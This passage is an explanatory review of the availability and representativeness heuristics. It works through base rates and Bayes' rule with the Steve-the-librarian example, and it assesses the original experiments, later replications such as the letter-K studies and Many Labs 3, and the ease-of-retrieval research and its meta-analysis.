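# The availability and representativeness heuristics, and the errors they cause when information is incomplete

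## Judging how common or how likely something is from incomplete information

The availability and representativeness heuristics are mental shortcuts for judging how common or likely something is. People using availability go by how easily examples come to mind, while people using representativeness go by resemblance. For example, a quiet, orderly man seems more likely to be a librarian than a farmer because he fits the usual picture of a librarian. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described both heuristics in a series of papers between 1971 and 1974 and ran experiments in which each led to predictable errors. Their work started the research program that psychologists call "heuristics and biases", which later spread into economics, law and medicine.

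People need such shortcuts because they almost never have a full count. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, begin with beliefs about who will win an election, whether a defendant is guilty and what the dollar will be worth, none of which anyone can look up. Even when a count exists, as with heart attacks among middle-aged men, the person judging seldom has it at hand. They have only their own memory and what the case in front of them looks like.

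A heuristic is a simple procedure for answering a hard question that usually works but can go wrong in predictable ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of judging distance by eye. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it seems. This rule is reasonable because, within any one scene, farther objects do look less sharp. But it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Such errors are a bias, a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard. Random errors, by contrast, fall on either side of the standard and tend to cancel out. In an earlier version of the article, a report from August 1973, Tversky and Kahneman add that people do not normally know that blur affects their sense of distance, and that knowing it does not make a sharp hilltop look any farther away. People can still learn to allow for the effect, for example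 by planning for a longer climb on a clear day.

For distance, the standard is a tape measure. For judgments of probability it is usually a small set of rules.

### The rules of probability, with small numbers

If 30 of the 100 people in an office play an instrument, and 12 of those 30 also sing in a choir, then a person picked at random has a 30% chance of playing an instrument and a 12% chance of doing both. The second probability can't be larger than the first, because everyone who does both is among the 30 who play. This is the conjunction rule: the probability of "A and B" can never exceed the probability of A or the probability of B. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, call it perhaps the most elementary principle of probability theory.

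A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Twelve of the twenty singers play an instrument, so the probability that a singer plays is 60%. Twelve of the thirty players sing, so the probability that a player sings is 40%. The two questions sound alike, but their answers differ because the office has more players than singers.

Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose the question is whether a randomly chosen colleague sings. Before one knows anything else, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. These prior odds come straight from the base rate, which is how common a category is in the relevant population before one knows anything about the individual case. Now it turns out that the colleague plays an instrument. How much should that move the odds? It depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence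 is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Among the 20 singers, 60% play. Among the 80 non-singers, 18 play, which is 22.5%. The ratio is about 2.67, and so:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 2.67 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%, the same answer that the head count gave.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used the rule in this form for their experiments in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They point out that people are justified in ignoring the base rate only when they expect to be infallible. In the formula, only an infinite likelihood ratio makes the prior odds irrelevant.

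### Steve the librarian

The standard example comes from the 1974 article. A former neighbor describes a man called Steve as shy and withdrawn, helpful, not much interested in people, tidy, and with "a passion for detail". The reader ranks how likely Steve is to be a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian, or physician. Tversky and Kahneman report that in problems of this type, people rank the occupations in exactly the same order by probability as by similarity to the description.

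Judging by similarity ignores how many farmers and librarians there are. In a passage of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* quoted by Econlib, Kahneman writes that the United States has more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian. If the ratio is exactly 20 to 1, and Steve's description is five times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer, then the prior odds that he is a librarian are 1 to 20, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the posterior odds are 5 to 20, or 1 to 4. Considering only those two occupations, the chance that Steve is a librarian is 20%.

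The same calculation can be done by counting people. In a group of 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, if half of the librarians and a tenth of the farmers fit the description of Steve as shy and tidy, then 50 librarians and 200 farmers fit it. Steve is one of these 250 people, and four out of five of them are farmers. The description raises the probability that he is a librarian from just under 5% to 20%. To raise it above one half, the description would have to be more than twenty times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer.

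Two of the inputs are open to question. The "five times better" is an assumption made for the example, and a reader who thinks meek and tidy farmers are very rare could use a larger number. The 20 depends on which people are counted. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in a retelling of the puzzle quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation, says the country has five times as many farmers as librarians, without limiting the count to men. With that base rate and the same likelihood ratio, the odds are even, and "librarian" is no longer a mistake. McKenzie (2005), in a review for the *Handbook of Cognition*, points out that any case belongs to indefinitely many populations, and that the choice among them can change the base rate considerably.

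The 1974 wording does not mention how Steve was chosen. In his later book, Kahneman asks readers to assume that Steve was "selected at random from a representative sample". The example needs this assumption because the national numbers of farmers and librarians would be the wrong place to start if the neighbor had picked Steve for being an unusual farmer, or if a library had supplied the description.

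Someone could defend answering "librarian" if they had weighed the numbers of farmers and librarians and settled on a high likelihood ratio. This doesn't justify the typical answer if, as Tversky and Kahneman claim, people ignore those numbers and judge only by how much Steve resembles a librarian or a farmer. The number of farmers doesn't affect how much he resembles one.

### From the intuitive statistician to heuristics and biases

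This differed sharply from what most researchers thought in the 1960s. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) trace the change in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles, containing more than 160 experiments, on how people estimate averages, variability, correlations and probabilities. They found people's answers close enough to the correct ones that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for psychological models. They described the human judge as an "intuitive statistician".

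The fit was never perfect, and Ward Edwards, who founded this line of research, had measured one discrepancy. His best-known task uses two bookbags of poker chips. One holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter chooses a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draws 12 chips from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. After each draw, the participant estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

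Bayes' rule gives the right answer at each step. The coin toss makes the prior odds 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.33, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. After eight red chips and four blue, the four extra reds give odds of about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

People revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little, which Edwards called conservatism. Edwards reviewed the evidence in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), describing changes of opinion as orderly but "insufficient in amount" and estimating that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. By that estimate, a person shown the draw of eight and four would answer between 66% and 84%. Edwards thought most of the error came from aggregation, because people understood what each chip meant but combined that information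 badly. In the three experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that the shortfall did not depend on the prior probabilities or the amount of data, but was smaller when each observation carried less information.

Conservatism may not be a fault outside the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent is likely to arrive at odds that are too extreme, and that someone who treats unreliable evidence as reliable will overestimate the odds. Overlapping and unreliable evidence is very common in ordinary life, so caution could well make judgments more accurate there, even though it makes them less accurate with poker chips.

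Tversky had been a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. When he presented the near-Bayesian view in Kahneman's seminar in Jerusalem, Kahneman did not believe it, because he knew he was "a lousy intuitive statistician" and did not think he was stupider than anyone else. The two soon began publishing together. Their 1971 paper was about research psychologists who put too much faith in small samples. In 1972 they introduced representativeness, and in 1973 they applied it to prediction and published a separate paper on availability. Their 1974 article in *Science* presented the results to a wide readership, along with a third heuristic, anchoring. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that by August 2020 the Scopus database listed 15,159 citations of the article, compared with 497 of the review by Peterson and Beach.

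In their 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that in evaluating evidence, man "is not Bayesian at all". They argued that people ignore their starting odds altogether, which seems to contradict Edwards's view that people stick too closely to them.

The bookbag and Steve results can largely be reconciled. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that people give too little weight to both new evidence and base rates. In effect, they treat both factors on the right-hand side of the formula as closer to 1 than they are. When a fair coin chooses the bookbag, the prior odds are already 1, so only the weak response to evidence can show. With Steve, the prior odds are 1 to 20, so neglecting them causes a large error.

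Lejarraga and Hertwig think that experimental method also helps explain why Edwards's results differed from Kahneman and Tversky's. Edwards's participants watched chips come out of a bag and revised their estimates hundreds of times. Kahneman and Tversky mostly gave people a short written problem and took a single answer. Of the 18 tasks behind the 1974 article, 16 relied on description alone, so participants had no chance to learn. This explanation is plausible, though Lejarraga and Hertwig doubt that it is the only one.

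Others had noticed the neglect of base rates before Tversky and Kahneman. Laplace may have described it in 1814, and in 1955 Meehl and Rosen complained that almost all research on psychological tests left out how common the diagnosis was to begin with. Tversky and Kahneman added an account of what people do instead of using base rates.

### The two heuristics

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people replace the hard judgment with an easier one. *Subjective probability* (1972) defines representativeness as judging an event or sample to be probable to the degree that it is similar in essential properties to the population it came from and reflects the salient features of the process that produced it. For instance, a series of coin tosses seems likely if about half are heads and the order is irregular. Their 1974 definition is broader and covers any question about whether an object belongs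 to a class or an event comes from a process. Judging by resemblance is roughly like using the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule and leaving out the prior odds.

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines the availability heuristic as judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples of it, or associations with it, could come to mind. One might judge the divorce rate in a town by recalling divorced acquaintances, or a politician's chance of defeat by imagining ways to lose support. A person need not recall anything, because a sense of how easy the recall would be is enough, much as one can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

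Both heuristics have some merit. Repetition strengthens associations, which Tversky and Kahneman call perhaps the oldest known law of memory. People who use the availability heuristic reason in the other direction, inferring from a strong association that something has probably happened often. The representativeness heuristic is useful because, in many situations, the outcome that best fits the evidence is also the more likely one. Errors occur when something changes how easily an event comes to mind, or how well it seems to fit the evidence, without changing how frequent it is, or the reverse. For example, a famous name is easier to recall than an obscure one, but each adds only one to a count of names.

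### Usually useful, and wrong by some standard

Tversky and Kahneman said from the start that the heuristics could be useful. In 1972 they wrote that the heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable estimates and quite often do not", but by 1974 they were calling them "highly economical and usually effective". McKenzie, following an earlier critic, Lola Lopes, observes that the 1974 article gives many examples of the errors and none of the effectiveness. Lejarraga and Hertwig add that Tversky, Kahneman and their close collaborators did not go on to test when the heuristics do well. The claim "usually effective" therefore rested on a sensible argument about memory and resemblance, not on a measured success rate. The early experiments could not have supplied that rate, because Kahneman and Tversky designed them so that the heuristic and the correct rule would give different answers.

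Kahneman and Tversky defended the focus on error by comparing errors in judgment to visual illusions, which psychologists study to understand normal sight. They also conceded in 1982 that "the method has become a significant part of the message".

In the same paper they explain that to call an answer an error, one has to compare it with an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics, and be sure that the person understood the question as the experimenter meant it. Comparing answers with facts applies an accuracy standard, which requires judgments to match the world. Comparing them with the rules of probability often applies a coherence standard, which requires a person's probabilities to agree with one another. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains, because the two add up to more than 100%.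 Someone in a wet town who gives a 5% chance of rain and a 95% chance of no rain every day is coherent but very inaccurate.

Coherence is attractive as a standard because for many questions nobody can say what the true probability is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) write that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probabilities of uncertain events and only constrains the relations among them. But coherence alone is a weak standard. The 1974 article gives the example of a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely with every head in a row. The gambler's probabilities can be consistent with one another, but they conflict with something else the gambler presumably believes, that earlier tosses do not affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman therefore also require a rational person's probabilities to fit with everything else the person believes. They admit that no simple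 formal procedure can check this, and the choice of standard has been central to the dispute over human rationality ever since.

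## Availability: judging frequency by what comes to mind

The first availability experiments mostly used an accuracy standard, because anyone can count the names in a list or the words on a page. In their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman looked for cases where ease of recall would mislead people about frequency. Their argument has four steps:

1. Common things are usually easier to recall or imagine than rare ones.
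2. Other factors, such as fame, also affect recall.
3. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.
4. So when something is easy to recall for a reason other than being common, people will overestimate how common it is.

Step 4 follows from the other three, and hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2. Step 3 describes a mental process that nobody can observe directly, and the main evidence for it was that people make the errors it predicts. This evidence depends on the assumption that no other way of judging would lead to the same errors, which is what most of the later dispute is about.

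### Grids, committees and names

To judge frequency by availability, people must be able to sense how easy recall would be without doing all of it. Tversky and Kahneman tested this first. They showed 42 people grids of nine letters. For eight grids, each person had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from the letters in two minutes. For another eight, they spent two minutes writing words. On average, people wrote 22.4 words for the easiest grid, TAPCERHOB, and 1.3 for the hardest, XUZONLCJM. Across the 16 grids, the average guess and the average number of words written correlated at 0.96. In a second study, 28 people recalled members of categories such as flowers or Russian novelists, and the correlation was 0.93.

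People ranked the problems almost perfectly, but their guesses were too close together. They expected to find 4.9 words in the hardest grid and only 16.0 in the easiest. The categories showed the same pattern. People expected to name 6.7 cities beginning with F but named 4.1, and they expected to name 18.7 four-legged animals but named 23.7. People often overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones when they judge frequency, which matters for the dispute about letters below.

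Tversky and Kahneman next looked for errors caused by availability. A group of ten people can form 45 committees of two and 45 committees of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a different group of eight. But committees of two are easier to picture. Ten people can be split into five separate pairs, whereas any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart. The researchers asked four groups, 118 people in all, to estimate the number of possible committees for sizes from two to eight. The median estimates fell as the committees grew, although the true number rises to 252 for committees of five and then falls again. Their 1974 article gives the median estimates as 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Another 178 people gave very similar answers when asked how many ways a bus could make a given number of stops on a route with ten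 stations.

Apart from committees of two, people's estimates were also far too low. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because people extrapolate from a first impression, and they showed the same effect with arithmetic. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The arithmetic task doesn't involve recalling examples, so the low estimates in the committee problem aren't evidence for availability. The evidence is that estimates fell as committee size increased, although nobody measured how easily people could think of committees of each size.

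The study of names did measure recall. Each person heard a recorded list of 39 names, read one every two seconds. Two of the four lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor counted as very famous, William Fulbright and Lana Turner as less famous. When 86 of the listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, they recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names.

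This result fits the theory well, but it shows only the direction of the error. The two sexes differed by a single name, so someone who thought the smaller group was ahead by 20 to 19 counted as wrong, just like someone who thought it was ahead by 30 to 9. Fame also does not always mislead people. *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* describes experiments in which people estimated how common surnames are and did not rely on ease of recall when fame was an obvious reason a name came to mind.

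### Pairs that seem to go together

People also misjudge how often two things occur together. The psychologist Loren Chapman showed people pairs of words in which each word from one set appeared equally often with each word from another. Although he warned them that they would have to report how often they had seen each pair, they reported seeing "lion–tiger" more often than "lion–eggs", and "bacon–eggs" more often than "bacon–tiger". Chapman called this an illusory correlation. People made the same error with pairs of unusually long words, and thought they had seen "blossom–notebook" more often than "boat–notebook".

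Loren and Jean Chapman then studied the question in clinical psychology, using materials that included the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and a clinician interprets it. They gave participants with no clinical training test results and diagnoses for hypothetical patients, and later asked how often particular signs and diagnoses had occurred together. A separate group had said that suspiciousness called to mind the eyes more than any other part of the body, and the participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. The participants "discovered" much of what clinicians commonly believed about the Draw-a-Person and Rorschach inkblot tests, although nobody had validated those beliefs. The illusion persisted even when the true correlation was negative, and it kept participants from noticing real correlations. A clinician could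 therefore become more confident in a rule after seeing many patients whose cases do not support it.

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results by availability, arguing that people take a strong association between two things as a sign that they have often occurred together. "Lion" and "tiger", however, were already strongly associated before anyone saw Chapman's list. To test this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman recorded 20 pairs of words, each occurring two or three times. Ten pairs were related by meaning or sound, such as "knife–fork" and "cake–fake", and ten were unrelated, such as "head–fork". Thirty listeners received the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. For pairs they had heard three times, they recalled 85% of the related ones and 41% of the unrelated ones. Another 68 listeners judged how often each pair had occurred and gave higher answers for the related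 pairs, although both kinds had occurred equally often.

Another study used pairs of personality traits, with each trait in only one pair. Listeners recalled 41% of related pairs such as "alert–witty" and 19% of unrelated pairs such as "clumsy–mature". Again, a separate group judged the related pairs to be more frequent. But Tversky and Kahneman called this bias "slight", and people's judgments were generally accurate.

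Tversky and Kahneman also cite several experiments in which people judged whether a symptom goes with a disease by counting the cases that had both, giving little weight to cases that lacked one or the other. In their example, a clinician remembers many depressed patients who attempted suicide. Those memories are a poor guide to how likely a depressed patient is to attempt it, because that also depends on how many depressed patients never did, and those patients are harder to remember.

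### Does K come first or third?

In the best-known of the 1973 studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. A typical text has about twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K, but the researchers expected people to say that the word starts with K, because "kitchen" and "king" come to mind faster than "ask" and "like".

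Tversky and Kahneman chose their letters from a published count of English text that left out words of one or two letters. Eight consonants appeared more often in third place than in first. They dropped X and Z because both are rare, and D because it is more common in third place only in three-letter words, leaving K, L, N, R and V. They told 152 people to ignore words of fewer than three letters, then asked whether each letter appears more often first or third, and by what ratio.

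Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the five letters, and the other 47 chose third. A majority chose first place for each letter, and the median estimate for each was 2 to 1 in favor of first. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the error, nor did asking each person about only one letter or asking different people about the two positions.

Lopes and Oden objected in 1991 that these five letters are unusual. Twelve of the twenty consonants in the count appear more often in first place than in third. Someone who knew this about consonants in general, but nothing about K in particular, would sensibly answer "first" without needing to recall any words. They would be wrong about all five letters only because Tversky and Kahneman had picked exceptions.

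Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested this explanation against availability and a third possibility. They worked in German with 13 letters, both vowels and consonants, and asked about first and second place in a word. Tversky and Kahneman had not measured ease of recall in their letter study, so Sedlmeier and colleagues first measured it in two ways. They gave 131 students ten seconds to write as many words as they could with a given letter in a given place, and they asked 20 students to say one such word aloud as fast as possible. Words were easier to recall, on average, when the letter came first, by both measures. About 60% of the words the students wrote had the letter first. This was apparently the first direct test of the assumption that words are easier to search for by their first letter,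 and it supported step 2 of the original argument.

If people judged letters by ease of recall, they should therefore lean toward first place for nearly all of the 13. If they used Lopes and Oden's shortcut, they should give one answer for all consonants and another for all vowels. The third possibility, which Sedlmeier and colleagues called "regressed frequencies", is that readers keep a rough record of where each letter occurs but give estimates that are too close to the middle. From an earlier study of letter frequencies they took the size of this pull to be 70%, which gives the formula:

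estimated % in first place = actual % − 0.7 × (actual % − 50)

When G is one of the first two letters of a German word, it comes first 99% of the time, so the formula predicts an estimate of about 65%. For R, the figure is about 20%, and the formula predicts an estimate of 41%.

Three studies compared the predictions with people's estimates. In the first, 114 students judged eight letters each. In the second, 390 students judged a single letter each, which should have favored the shortcut about consonants and vowels. In the third, 77 students first spent 90 seconds per letter producing words with each of four letters in first and second place. This should have encouraged them to rely on recall in their later judgments. The table gives a correlation-like measure of how closely the estimates followed each predicted pattern.

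| Study and letters | Number of words recalled | Speed of recall | Consonant or vowel | Regressed frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, mixed | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1, consonants only | 0.24 | 0.29 | – | 0.51 |
| 2, all 13 letters | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 3, mixed | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 3, consonants only | 0.32 | 0.34 | – | 0.55 |

The regressed-frequencies account fit best every time, though with the mixed lists it only slightly outperformed the consonant-or-vowel shortcut. The clearest evidence against both rival accounts came from C, R, N and L, the four consonants that are more common in second place in German. In the second study, the median estimate for first place was no higher than 50% for any of these letters. Producing words beforehand raised the estimates for first place slightly but did not change the order of the letters.

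Sedlmeier and colleagues also suggested why people's estimates might be drawn toward the middle. Letters such as B and P have similar shapes, so memory may partly confuse them. In two computer models of memory, estimates moved closer to the middle when patterns overlapped more. Later models of noisy memory predict a similar effect for many other judgments.

Sedlmeier and colleagues concluded that textbooks should revise their account of the letter study. Their results count against the claim that people judge letter frequencies by trying to recall words. But they did not repeat the 1973 study, and regressed frequencies can't explain its result. If K is in third place twice as often as in first, first place accounts for 33% of its appearances in the two positions, and the formula predicts an estimate of 45%. The median estimate in 1973 was 67%, and regression pulls estimates toward the middle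 but never past it. The researchers recognized that something else must account for the difference, and suggested that Tversky and Kahneman's participants may have failed to ignore short words or been misled by the unusual choice of letters.

### What happened when others repeated it

Sedlmeier and colleagues describe a study in English by White, who added five consonants that are more common in first place than in third to the original five. People placed all five new letters correctly. Of the original five, they correctly put N, R and V in third place but got K and L wrong.

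The other is much larger. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the original task with the same five letters at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52%) favored first place for most of the letters, compared with 69% in 1973. In the standardized units that psychologists use to compare effects, the bias shrank from 0.82 to 0.09. It was still statistically distinguishable from zero, but a 52 to 48 split does not suggest a strong intuition.

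The results for single letters look much like White's. People favored first place for K and L, and third place for N, and were evenly divided for R and V. This pattern fits every account poorly. People should have favored first place for all five letters if they went by ease of recall or by a general rule about consonants, and third place for all five if they used regressed frequencies.

Ebersole and colleagues also asked for ratios, and on that measure they report a much stronger bias toward first place, with an effect size of 0.50. This figure is hard to interpret. They write that people estimated how often a letter comes first for every ten times it comes third, so an answer below ten should favor third place. Yet they score such answers as favoring first place, so either their description of the question or their reading of the scores must be reversed.

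The original result has held up in a weak form, but its explanation has less support. People lean toward first place when their judgments of K, L, N, R and V are taken together. If they do so because words come to mind more easily by their first letter, the same lean should appear for other letters. Studies using only those five letters cannot test this explanation against its rivals, however many people take part, because all five are more common in third place. The German studies could, because they also included letters that are more common in first place. However, German spelling follows pronunciation more closely than English spelling does, and the German studies asked about second place rather than third, so people may have used a different method there.

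Researchers can also define ease in more than one way. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the number of words recalled and the speed of recalling one, and acknowledge that they could not rule out every other version. Tversky and Kahneman's definition included a feeling of ease without actual recall, which neither measure captures.

### Does recall cause the judgment?

The study of names is stronger evidence for availability than the study of letters, because it showed that the names people overcounted were also the ones they recalled better. But fame might improve recall and separately make a group of names seem larger, without recall influencing the judgment. The memory researcher Benton Underwood and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for repeated words in 1971, suggesting that people rehearse some words more than others and that the rehearsal increases both recall and judged frequency.

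Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, tried to settle this by changing how memorable the obscure names were. If people judge by recall, making those names easier to recall should make them seem more numerous. In their first experiment, 95 students saw two lists. One had 40 famous men and 30 women whose names came from the telephone directory. The other had 20 famous women and 15 unknown men, with each man's name shown three times. The students estimated the share of each sex, counting each name only once. The famous sex made up 57% of the names in both lists. Students put it at 64% for the first list and 56% for the second. They recalled 7% of the unknown names from the first list and 28% from the second.

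A later experiment used lists with 30 men and 30 women. Showing the obscure names five times each raised recall of them from 6% to 41%, and the estimated share of the famous sex fell to 47%. When Lewandowsky and Smith instead left the obscure names on the screen longer and alternated their colors, estimates again moved in the expected direction. Because two quite different methods had changed recall and estimates together, they argued recall was probably the cause, though they admitted the argument was "still correlational".

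Their own results give some reason for doubt. With five repetitions, famous names still made up 52% of the names people recalled, but people estimated their share at 47%. The difference is small, but it suggests that repetition affected the estimates in some way other than through recall, perhaps by making the names feel familiar. Changing the display avoids this problem, but it raised recall of the obscure names only from 6% to 9%. Within each condition, people who recalled a higher proportion of famous names also did not reliably give higher estimates. Lewandowsky and Smith attribute this to the narrow range of scores.

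Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people estimate frequency by recalling examples. In one, described by Lewandowsky and Smith, Alba and colleagues varied how long people had to judge the number of words from each category in a list. If people were recalling examples, extra time should have changed their answers, but it made no difference. However, Greene (1989), in *On the relationship between categorical frequency estimation and cued recall*, found that three changes to the task, including grouping the words of a category together in the list and giving people additional cues, affected recall and estimates in the same way. Greene concluded that people use the category name to retrieve examples and then base their estimate on a count of them. Bruce, Hockley and Craik (1991), in *Availability and category-frequency estimation*, also found strong correlations between estimates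 and recall, but only under certain conditions.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. Manis and colleagues (1993), in *Availability Heuristic in Judgments of Set Size and Frequency of Occurrence*, distinguish judging how many different members a category has from judging how often a particular item occurred. They considered the evidence for availability "not fully convincing" for judgments of set size and noted several reports against it for judgments of frequency. A later study, *Set-size and Frequency-of-occurrence Judgements in Young and Older Adults*, used path analysis, which separates direct from indirect influences, and found that repeating words affected both kinds of judgment independently of how many examples people could recall.

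The letter question is closer to the second kind, because a text repeats its words. Every "know" on a page adds to the count for K in first place, but someone listing words that start with K would normally write "know" once. When Sedlmeier and colleagues asked students to produce words, most repeated none. Yet the estimates from the students who judged letter frequencies put the letters in nearly the same order as a count that included every repetition.

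## Is it the ease of recall or the examples recalled?

Tversky and Kahneman defined availability by ease, but in their experiments the things that came to mind more easily usually also came to mind in greater numbers. Listeners who thought the famous group of names was larger might have gone by how quickly those names came to mind, or they might have recalled more of them and answered from that sample. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out that the 1973 studies of names and letters fit both accounts. A study by Gabrielcik and Fazio also fits both. They flashed words containing T too briefly for people to notice, and people then gave higher estimates of how common such words are, perhaps because T words came to mind more easily, or perhaps because more of them did.

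If people judged by the examples they recall rather than by how easily they recall them, the availability heuristic would be rather trivial. As Shelley Taylor remarked in 1982, "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

### Six examples or twelve

To separate the two accounts, Schwarz and colleagues used a task in which recalling more examples would feel harder. They asked students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and to rate their own assertiveness. In pretests, most people could easily think of eight or nine occasions but struggled to get past ten. If students judge by content, those who recall 12 examples should rate themselves as more assertive, because they have twice as much evidence. If students judge by ease, the same group should rate themselves as less assertive, because the examples were hard to find. Other students described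 unassertive behavior, for which both predictions are reversed.

The table shows how assertive participants rated themselves on average, on a scale up to 10 in the first experiment and up to 9 in the others. Higher numbers mean greater assertiveness.

| Experiment | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (40 students) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
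| 2 (158 students) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 (78 students), music does not explain the feeling | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 3, music explains the feeling | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first experiment, the students found it harder to recall 12 examples than 6, and their self-ratings followed the ease of recall. Those who had described 12 unassertive acts even rated themselves as more assertive than those who had described 12 assertive ones. However, with about ten students per group, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which had a larger sample, and there it was significant.

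The content of the examples could still explain these results if people asked for 12 ran out of good ones and the weak examples at the end diluted the strong ones. To check this, Schwarz and colleagues had two judges rate the last two examples from five students in each group of the second experiment. The last examples from students who wrote 12 were, if anything, more extreme than those from students who wrote 6. This is evidence against dilution, though the sample was small.

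The third experiment tested whether the ease or difficulty of recall would still affect students' judgments of themselves if they could attribute it to something else. Students listened to meditation music while they wrote. The researchers told some of them that the music helped people remember behaving assertively, and told others that it helped people remember feeling insecure. A student who struggled to find 12 assertive examples could then blame music that supposedly brought insecure moments to mind. A student who easily found six could credit music that supposedly helped. In either case, she would learn little about herself from the feeling and should stop relying on it. When the music supposedly had the opposite effect, it could not explain the feeling, which should have made the feeling seem more informative.

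The self-ratings followed ease of recall when the music could not explain that ease, and went the opposite way when it could. This is the best evidence in the paper that a feeling was involved, because the music should not affect people who judge only by the content of their memories. The reversal was statistically significant overall, but the groups had only nine or ten students each. Only one of the four separate comparisons between 6 and 12 examples reached significance, and that was on a one-tailed test. The students also did not rate 12 examples as significantly harder than 6 this time, which is a problem for an experiment about the effects of difficulty.

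### What the published studies add up to

Hundreds of later studies used the task with judgments about politics, health, products and other subjects. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 effects from 263 studies in 142 published and unpublished papers collected by April 2014. The most relevant 298 effects came from conditions in which researchers expected the original result and asked people to judge the same thing they had just recalled. In these conditions, the correlation between being asked for few examples and giving the judgment that ease predicts averaged 0.25, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect. The average was −0.18 in conditions where researchers had added something to weaken or reverse the effect, such as a story about music.

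These averages are probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and a small study can usually reach significance only if it overestimates the effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson found signs of this bias and tried several corrections. One method fills in the apparently missing studies, and it reduced the average from 0.25 to 0.16. Another, called PET, fits a line relating the effects to their standard errors and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error, giving 0.10. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard errors and gives 0.19. Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred 0.19, following a common rule that PEESE is the better estimate when PET differs significantly from zero. They concluded that publication bias accounts for up to a third of the effect.

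They also looked at judgments only indirectly related to what people had recalled, such as how far away New York felt to people after they listed good or bad things about it. The average effect on these judgments was 0.26 before correction and 0.02 after correction with PET, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated how much of the effect comes from the feeling of ease. For 143 of the 298 effects, they could split the total into an indirect part and a direct part. The indirect part is the effect of the request on felt ease, multiplied by the association between felt ease and the judgment among people given the same request. The direct part is the rest. Each part averaged 0.11, so ease seemed to account for about half of the effect.

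The other half needs a different explanation. The number of examples recalled can't explain it, because that would push judgments in the opposite direction. Tormala and colleagues proposed that people asked for many examples may also think of more counterexamples. Kühnen suggested that asking about difficulty before the judgment hints at the answer the researchers want, but the order of the questions made little difference in the combined data.

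Even the half of the effect attributed to ease is uncertain, because researchers randomly assign how many examples people are asked to recall, but not how easy recall feels. Someone who considers herself very assertive may find every task easy, which would create an association between ease and the judgment without either causing the other. Imprecise measures of ease, on the other hand, make its role look smaller than it is. When Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both problems, the part of the effect that works through ease was usually smaller than the rest.

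### Larger samples

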